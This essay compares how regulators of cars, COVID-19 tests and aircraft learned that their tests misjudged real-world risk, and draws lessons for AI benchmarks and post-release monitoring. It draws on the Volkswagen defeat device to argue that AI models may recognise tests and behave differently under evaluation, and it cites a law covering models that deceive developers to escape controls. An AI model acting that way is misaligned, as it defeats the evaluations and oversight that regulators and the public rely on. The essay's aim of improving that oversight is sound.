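A regulator can test every new release with the right version of a benchmark and still misjudge the risk. Rerunning the benchmark shows whether a model's score has changed, but not whether officials still interpret the score correctly. Every run relies on the same assumptions about how people use the model, so if those assumptions are wrong, even consistent results can be misleading.

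Finding such an error requires information from outside the test. Regulators of cars, virus tests and airplanes have all needed such information, but they have differed widely in how fast they got it and acted on it.

### The gap between official and real car emissions

In 2009, the European Union adopted limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Emissions are measured in a laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. The test at the time, the New European Driving Cycle, used gentle acceleration and left the air conditioning off. Manufacturers also learned to exploit its tolerances, for example by choosing tires that rolled unusually easily. Laboratories could repeat the results, so the problem wasn't visible in the test data.

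The evidence came from drivers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared official values with the fuel use that car owners logged on a German website:

gap = real emissions / official emissions − 1

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, put the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. Much of the official reduction therefore did not occur on the road. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) calculated that official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, on the old test's scale, while their emissions on the road fell by 5.8%.

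In September 2017 the EU began to phase in a longer and faster test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure. The ICCT could compare cars registered in 2018 with both tests:

| Year of registration | Official test | Source of road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | about 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | about 8% |
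| 2023 | New | Drivers' logs | about 12% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids only | New | On-board meters | 401% |

The new test removed most of the gap, but the gap then began to grow again. The last two rows come from meters that record a car's lifetime fuel use and distance, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021. Workshops and inspectors read the meters, and some cars send the data wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues had readings from about 8 million cars.

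The meters show a larger gap than the drivers' logs, probably because the logs cover mostly private cars and company cars tend to have larger gaps. So data from real use can also mislead if it comes from an unusual group of users. The 2023 readings cover only 13% of that year's cars and may include too many expensive models.

The large gap between official and real emissions for plug-in hybrids comes mainly from a wrong assumption about how often people drive on electricity. Suppose such a car emits nothing on electricity and 150 grams per kilometer on fuel. If the test assumes that people drive electrically 80% of the time, the official value is 30 grams per kilometer. If they do so only 20% of the time, the car really emits 120 grams, which is 300% more, even though the laboratory measured both modes correctly. A benchmark can fail in the same way if it measures a model accurately with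 and without tools but officials misjudge how often people use the tools.

EU law now requires the Commission to monitor the meter data so that official values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. By the end of 2026, the Commission must also assess a way of correcting manufacturers' results, starting in 2030, for growth in the gap. Díaz and colleagues would start the correction in 2027 by lowering manufacturers' targets in proportion to that growth. With a gap of 18%, a target of 100 grams means 118 grams on the road. If the gap grows to 24%, lowering the target to 95 grams keeps the road figure at about 118. The regulator can make this correction while it is still working out what is wrong with the test.

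### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The Volkswagen scandal concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and deliberate cheating. It came to light through a study the ICCT commissioned to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, as Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, recounts. For this study, West Virginia University tested three diesel cars sold in the United States.

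In spring 2013, the researchers drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 around California on routes that included highways, city streets and mountain roads. The cars carried measuring equipment that WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes as a scaled-down laboratory the size of a couple of shoe boxes.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hills. But when California's air regulator put the two Volkswagens through the official laboratory cycle, they emitted about half the limit or less. The researchers had checked the cars for faults and measured them with warm engines,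 so neither faults nor cold engines explained the high road readings. They still warned against generalizing from three cars.

Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and its engineers admitted the cheating to California officials in September 2015, 16 months after the report. The cars' software detected an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the full emission controls on only during a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars at about 590,000.

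The EPA had already been checking cars in use, but it did so in laboratories, where Volkswagen's software could detect the test just as it had at approval. An AI regulator would repeat this mistake if it checked released models only by rerunning the benchmark, since some models can recognize a test. Gasser and colleagues point out that a model might adapt to test conditions without any instruction from its developer, so even an honest developer's model could behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

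A week after its first violation notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would screen for such software. The EU made on-road tests part of the approval of new car models in September 2017. An AI equivalent would compare benchmark results with a random sample of ordinary sessions, chosen by someone other than the developer.

### COVID-19 tests and a changing virus

Many laboratory tests for COVID-19 detect particular stretches of the virus's genetic material, which companies chose using a sequence published in January 2020. If a mutation changes one of those stretches, the test can miss infections even though the kit has not changed since it was approved.

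According to FDA's *Policy for Evaluating Impact of Viral Mutations on COVID-19 Tests (Revised)* (2023), the agency regularly compared the genetic sequences each test targeted with virus genomes in public databases, rather than waiting for doctors to report missed cases. It treated a mutation as significant if more than 5% of at least 2,000 recent sequences contained it. For a 5% rate in a random sample of 2,000, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The agency also watched rarer variants if credible reports suggested that they spread faster or caused worse disease.

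The monitoring led to a safety alert in January 2021. The next month, the FDA recommended that manufacturers check their own tests against new sequences. Wilson and Tiedy-Stevenson note in *FDA issues new policy for evaluating impact of viral mutations on COVID-19* that this was voluntary, but that the agency could ask for more testing and revoke a test's authorization if the results were poor. In September 2021, the FDA made evaluating mutations a condition of authorization and required manufacturers to update their labels.

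The omicron variant reached the United States about two months later. The FDA soon identified three tests that it expected to miss the variant, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency thought they were not widely used. Two of them each looked for only one stretch of the virus's genome. The FDA listed one of these, from Tide Laboratories, by December 7 and authorized a repaired version on December 22. The third test looked for two stretches, but both were in the gene for the spike protein, where omicron had many mutations. Its manufacturer eventually withdrew it.

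Another 28 tests could no longer detect one of their targets in omicron, but the FDA expected them to keep working because they had other targets. According to FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Mutations*, the missing signal helped laboratories pick out samples that might contain the new variant. A benchmark maintainer could copy this design by measuring an ability with several sets of tasks from different sources. If results on one set suddenly diverged from the others, the maintainer would know which set to investigate. But if all the sets were drawn from the same collection of old software changes, they could fail together, like the two targets on the spike gene.

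The intrusion benchmark could have a similar early warning. Its original method assumes one model working alone with 50 commands. Each month the agency could ask providers what share of relevant sessions involved more than 50 commands or several copies of a model working together, and open a review if the share passed 5%. The agency would then learn, before anyone was hurt, that the assumption had failed. Unlike virus genomes, which are in public databases, records of AI use belong to companies and contain private information, so the agency would need legal access to at least the totals.

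### Twenty years to change the icing test

On October 31, 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after circling in freezing drizzle while it waited to land in Chicago. All 68 people on board died. Ice had formed on the wings behind the inflatable rubber strips that break ice off the front edge. This ice disturbed the airflow over the ailerons, the panels that control roll, and the airplane rolled out of control.

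The ATR had passed its icing certification. The test conditions, which came from research in the 1940s, covered clouds with typical droplets up to about 0.05 millimeters across. Drops of freezing drizzle can be ten times as wide, and they run further back along the wing before they freeze. The certification was accurate for small droplets but did not cover large ones. ATR airplanes had also rolled unexpectedly in icing conditions several times before the crash.

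The FAA acted quickly on the airplanes already flying. It restricted ATR flights in icing conditions within weeks, had the rubber strips enlarged the following year, and in 1996 told crews of similar airplanes to leave severe icing. Changing the certification conditions took much longer. Accident investigators recommended the change in 1996, and the FAA gave the task to an advisory committee in 1997. The agency published a proposal in 2010 and the final rule in November 2014, 20 years after the crash.

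The rule added freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the conditions for new designs of large airplanes that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have unpowered flight controls. A manufacturer can show that its airplane flies safely in all of these conditions, in some of them, or only long enough to detect and leave them.

Some of the delay was justified, because nobody had enough measurements of large drops to write a realistic test, and research airplanes had to spend several winters collecting them. An AI agency could face the same problem after an attack that its benchmark failed to predict. But if each version of the benchmark lasts ten months, a 20-year delay would span 24 versions. The FAA's temporary limits are worth copying, since an agency could require providers to restrict a risky tool within days and spend the following months working out how to test it.

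### Field evidence about AI in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the fuel meter. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers about monitoring AI after release. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

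Participants in the workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the companies that build products on it share that information. Detailed monitoring can also invade users' privacy. Rao and colleagues document these obstacles but do not prescribe a method.

Incident reports are one source of evidence. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights, and cases in which a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. From January 2027, New York will require reports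 within 72 hours.

These reports will help officials respond to emergencies, but they are less useful for checking a benchmark. California's law sets a high threshold for reporting, and the public will get only anonymized yearly summaries, beginning in 2027. Nobody can match an anonymous incident with a particular model's score. Public incident databases have lower thresholds, but Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria and that no central body collects the reports.

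Incident counts also mean little unless they are compared with the amount of use. Suppose model A scores 70 on a safety test and has six incidents in 20 million sessions, while model B scores 50 and has three in 2 million. Model A has twice as many incidents but only a fifth of model B's rate (0.3 per million sessions, compared with 1.5). A regulator that looked only at the counts would conclude that the test ranked the models in the wrong order.

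Uplift trials can provide the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model and measure how much the model helps. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on its draft guidance for such trials, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for super intelligence).

### The same medical cases with and without people

A trial can also show directly whether a benchmark score predicts performance in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported one in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or to join a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. Participants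 had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The participants who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't use a correct suggestion from the model. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients predicted these problems. A benchmark maintainer might be tempted to use simulated patients because they cost less than testing with people.

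The participants acted out written scenarios, and people with real symptoms might take more care. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's products. But the models and scenarios were the same in both rows, so the drop from 94.9% must come from having people use the models. A rule that approved a medical chatbot for public use based on its exam score would have used the wrong measure.

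### A procedure for feedback

A 2026 NIST report sketches how to evaluate whether an AI standard meets its goals, including promoting innovation, minimizing harm and promoting public trust. Goals that broad are hard to check against a score, so an agency needs a narrower prediction. The agency should publish that prediction before the benchmark takes effect, because otherwise it could later decide that almost any outcome was what it had expected.

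An agency setting a benchmark for software that writes up doctors' notes might predict that if a product scores 90% or more, at most 5% of its notes will contain a serious error. It then has to specify the outcome to measure, who collects the data and how. The developer shouldn't choose the notes, so hospitals could pick 400 at random every three months and have doctors who don't know which product wrote them check them against recordings of the appointments.

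The agency also has to decide how many serious errors should trigger a revision. At the predicted error rate of 5%, the doctors would find 20 on average. If 30 or more trigger a revision, a product with that error rate has about a 2% chance of causing an unnecessary one, while a product with a 10% error rate has about a 96% chance of causing one. When there are several products, the agency should also check whether those with higher scores make fewer errors, since a test used for purchasing has to rank them correctly.

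When a prediction fails, the pattern of the failures suggests what to repair:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors occur mostly in setups that the test excludes | People use the product differently from the test | Change the test conditions |
| The model does worse on ordinary work than on the same tasks in the test | It recognizes the test, or has seen the items | Use disguised, fresh items |
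| Errors occur mostly in one kind of case | The test leaves out those cases | Add items of that kind |
| Errors rise by a similar amount for every product | The work has become harder | Reset the threshold |

The rule can distort the outcomes used to check the benchmark. Suppose the government reviews every model that scores 60 or more on the intrusion benchmark, and their developers then add strong safeguards. Those models may be used in fewer attacks than models that score 55. Officials might conclude that the score doesn't predict risk, when the reviews have actually worked. The agency should therefore record which safeguards each model had and compare models with similar safeguards.

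Gasser and colleagues recommend a permanent check on whether metrics still measure what they are supposed to, and warn that monitoring after release can also become less reliable. For example, if hospitals learned that high error counts led to extra paperwork, they might classify fewer errors as serious. Having a second group of doctors recheck 50 of the notes would reveal this.

### Risks too severe to wait for

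This procedure relies on counting failures, so it can't be the main check on a benchmark for catastrophic risks. Even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 10% a year, there is still a 35% chance.

One substitute is to count near misses, such as a model that gets into a power company's network but does no damage. The earlier incidents with ATR airplanes were warnings of this kind. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each disaster, and companies have reasons not to report them.

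Testers can break a catastrophe into steps and safely test a model on each one. Suppose an attack on a power grid requires breaking in, reaching the control system and avoiding detection, and a model manages each step in half of the exercises. If the steps are independent, the whole attack would succeed 12.5% of the time. If the same skill decides all three, the figure could be as high as 50%. The exercises should therefore include some complete attacks on practice networks with active defenders.

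For biological risks, researchers can run uplift trials with harmless materials. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the skills needed to build a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, even though models did well on written biology benchmarks.

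That result suggests that the benchmarks overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners. It is only weak evidence that the models gave no help, because few people in either group succeeded and the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. It is also of little use for judging how much models help experts, or how much the models of late 2026 help anyone. An agency would have to repeat such trials as models improve, and a trial that takes months may finish after the next model is released.

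The agency should require less evidence to open a revision of a benchmark when the potential harm is greater. For a benchmark on doctors' notes, it can wait for 30 errors. For a benchmark on power grid attacks, one credible near miss by a model that scored below the threshold should be enough, because a false alarm would take up only some of the agency experts' time.
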